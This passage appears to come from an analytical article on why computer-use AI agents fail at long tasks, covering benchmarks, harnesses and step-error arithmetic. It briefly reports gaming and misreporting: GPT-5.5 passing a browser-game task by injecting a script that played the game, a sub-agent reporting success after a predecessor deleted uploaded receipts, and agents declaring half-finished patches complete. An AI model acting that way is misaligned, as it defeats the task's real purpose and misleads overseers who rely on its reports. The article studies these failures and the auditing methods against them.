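GPT-5.5 completed a larger share of tasks in all four hidden-state groups than it did overall, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of them. Both did worse at following tutorials. XLANG Lab relies mainly on a separate analysis of whether each run reached the difficulty in question and failed because of it. Raw scores can mislead because an agent may fail for another reason or find a way around the difficulty. GPT-5.5, for example, passed a browser-game task by injecting a script that played the game. Even so, hidden state looks like one of several weaknesses rather than the main one.

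Working through a screen is still likely to make this problem worse. When a text agent prints a file, the contents enter its record as text. A computer-use agent sees a receipt only while the receipt's window is open. Once it switches to the expense form, new screenshots don't show the amount, so the agent needs either a note of the amount or the old screenshot.

At about 1,200 image blocks each, 318 screenshots come to roughly 380,000 blocks, so some harnesses discard old ones. The harness that Shen and colleagues used kept only the last three. XLANG Lab found that agents often keep important facts only in their own reasoning, in compressed form. In the expense-claim run, the agent read the account codes at step 9 and was only starting to fill in the new form at step 290. Yuan says agents commonly get a hard part of a task right and then enter a simple number wrongly because they read it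 hundreds of steps earlier. An agent could avoid such errors by keeping notes in a file or reopening the receipt.

### Long repetitive tasks

Repetitive tasks test whether an agent can keep doing correctly what it has already done once. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 of these tasks, including entering receipts into an expense report, grading a class's exam papers and filling in insurance claims. Each task takes a person roughly 50 to 200 steps. Five people who had not helped build the tasks completed 82.62% of them. The best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer-use tools, completed 11.53%.

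GPT-5.4 filled in 68.3% of individual fields correctly and completed 51.4% of subtasks, such as entering one receipt in full. Its errors accumulated on longer tasks. Its subtask completion fell only from 54.9% on tasks that people finish within 100 steps to 47.9% on longer ones, but its whole-task completion fell from 16.2% to 6.8%.

Many failures were omissions. In an insurance task with five supporting files, GPT-5.4 entered two and moved on to the closing email. It attached no files, typed the subject into the address field and never sent the message. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes misread a confirmation such as "Invoice submitted successfully" as a sign that the whole job is done.

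Dividing the work among several agents lowered subtask success from 25.3% to 16.0% in a test by Wu and colleagues, who used the Agent S2.5 framework with GPT-5. One agent split each task and assigned each receipt or file to a new agent. In one run, the agent handling the fifth receipt deleted receipts that were already uploaded, looked for the file in the wrong folder and stopped. The next agent, which had no information about this, found the number fields already filled, uploaded a receipt and reported success.

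Human demonstrations helped much more. Wu and colleagues recorded one demonstration of a few subtasks and gave the agent the relevant part at each step, which raised subtask success from 25.3% to 41.2%. This suggests that some failures came from not knowing the procedure rather than forgetting it.

### Keeping a record and checking it independently

*LongHorizon-Harness*, from a team at Alibaba, also gives each part of a task to a fresh agent, but it keeps a record between rounds. A manager model reads the record and sets one subtask, which an executor carries out. An auditor with read-only access then inspects the files or the screen, and the manager marks the subtask complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The auditor sees the executor's summary but not its reasoning, so it doesn't simply inherit the executor's mistakes.

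The record helped in one network-analysis task. An agent in Anthropic's Claude Code harness recognised that a dialog wasn't responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. With the new harness, the record listed the failed dialog and the evidence still missing. Later executors collected that evidence, and the score rose to 0.92.

The last column of the table shows the estimated effect on the 50% time horizon, using METR's shortcut and a slope of 0.6. The Alibaba team did not calculate these estimates.

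| Test | Model | Completed before | Completed after | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (screen and commands) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 4.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (commands only) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 1.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | 2.4 |

WeaveBench is the best evidence for the method because both runs used the same model, tools and permissions. The OSWorld 2.0 comparisons are weaker because the earlier agents used the screen with one action per step, whereas the new harness also provided a command line. The number of completed tasks is also small, rising from three to nine for Qwen 3.7-Plus and from seven to 12 for Claude Opus 4.7.

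The gains can require many more tokens. With checking, Qwen 3.7-Plus used 3.6 times as many output tokens on OSWorld 2.0 and 2.3 times as many total tokens on WeaveBench. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, it used 24% fewer, so checking can also reduce token use by preventing wasted work.

### Text agents lose track too

None of these failures is unique to screens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work on long tasks, describes agents on software projects forgetting earlier decisions, declaring half-finished patches complete and drifting from their goals. The improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also suggests that the failures aren't specific to screens, because its tasks don't involve one.

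GPT-5.5's runs on OSWorld 2.0 also suggest that relying on the screen isn't what causes agents to stop too early. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, yet it stopped too early slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7, which relied more on the visible interface. Looping may be more closely tied to screen use, since GPT-5.5 got stuck in repeated attempts much less often. But the two models differ in other ways, so their working styles may not explain these differences.

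Text agents do have an advantage in correcting mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without an outside check. Programming provides many such checks, such as failed tests and error messages, while a spreadsheet usually accepts a wrong amount without showing an error. This would help explain why text agents reach horizons of 16 hours or more despite having the same weaknesses.

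Text agents may also accumulate fewer errors because each step does more. At 99.4% success per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 115 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 took one step for about every 18 seconds of human work on OSWorld 2.0, and at that rate 115 steps cover about 35 minutes. If each step covered two minutes of human work, the same 115 steps would cover almost four hours.

But larger steps can be riskier. GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps per OSWorld 2.0 task and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318, yet they completed nearly the same share of tasks, 13.0% and 13.9%. The formula gives per-step success rates of 97.9% for GPT-5.5 and 99.4% for Claude. Taking fewer steps doesn't lengthen the horizon if the risk per step rises enough to offset the reduction.

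The matched experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the problem is specific to screens. Better record-keeping and checking multiplied Qwen 3.7-Plus's horizon by 4.8 on tasks that mix screen and command-line work, and by 1.6 on command-line tasks. The first gain is about three times the second, a difference of 1.6 doublings, while a 20- to 50-fold gap is 4.3 to 5.6 doublings. The estimate rests on one model and two quite different benchmarks, and a better harness might recover more.
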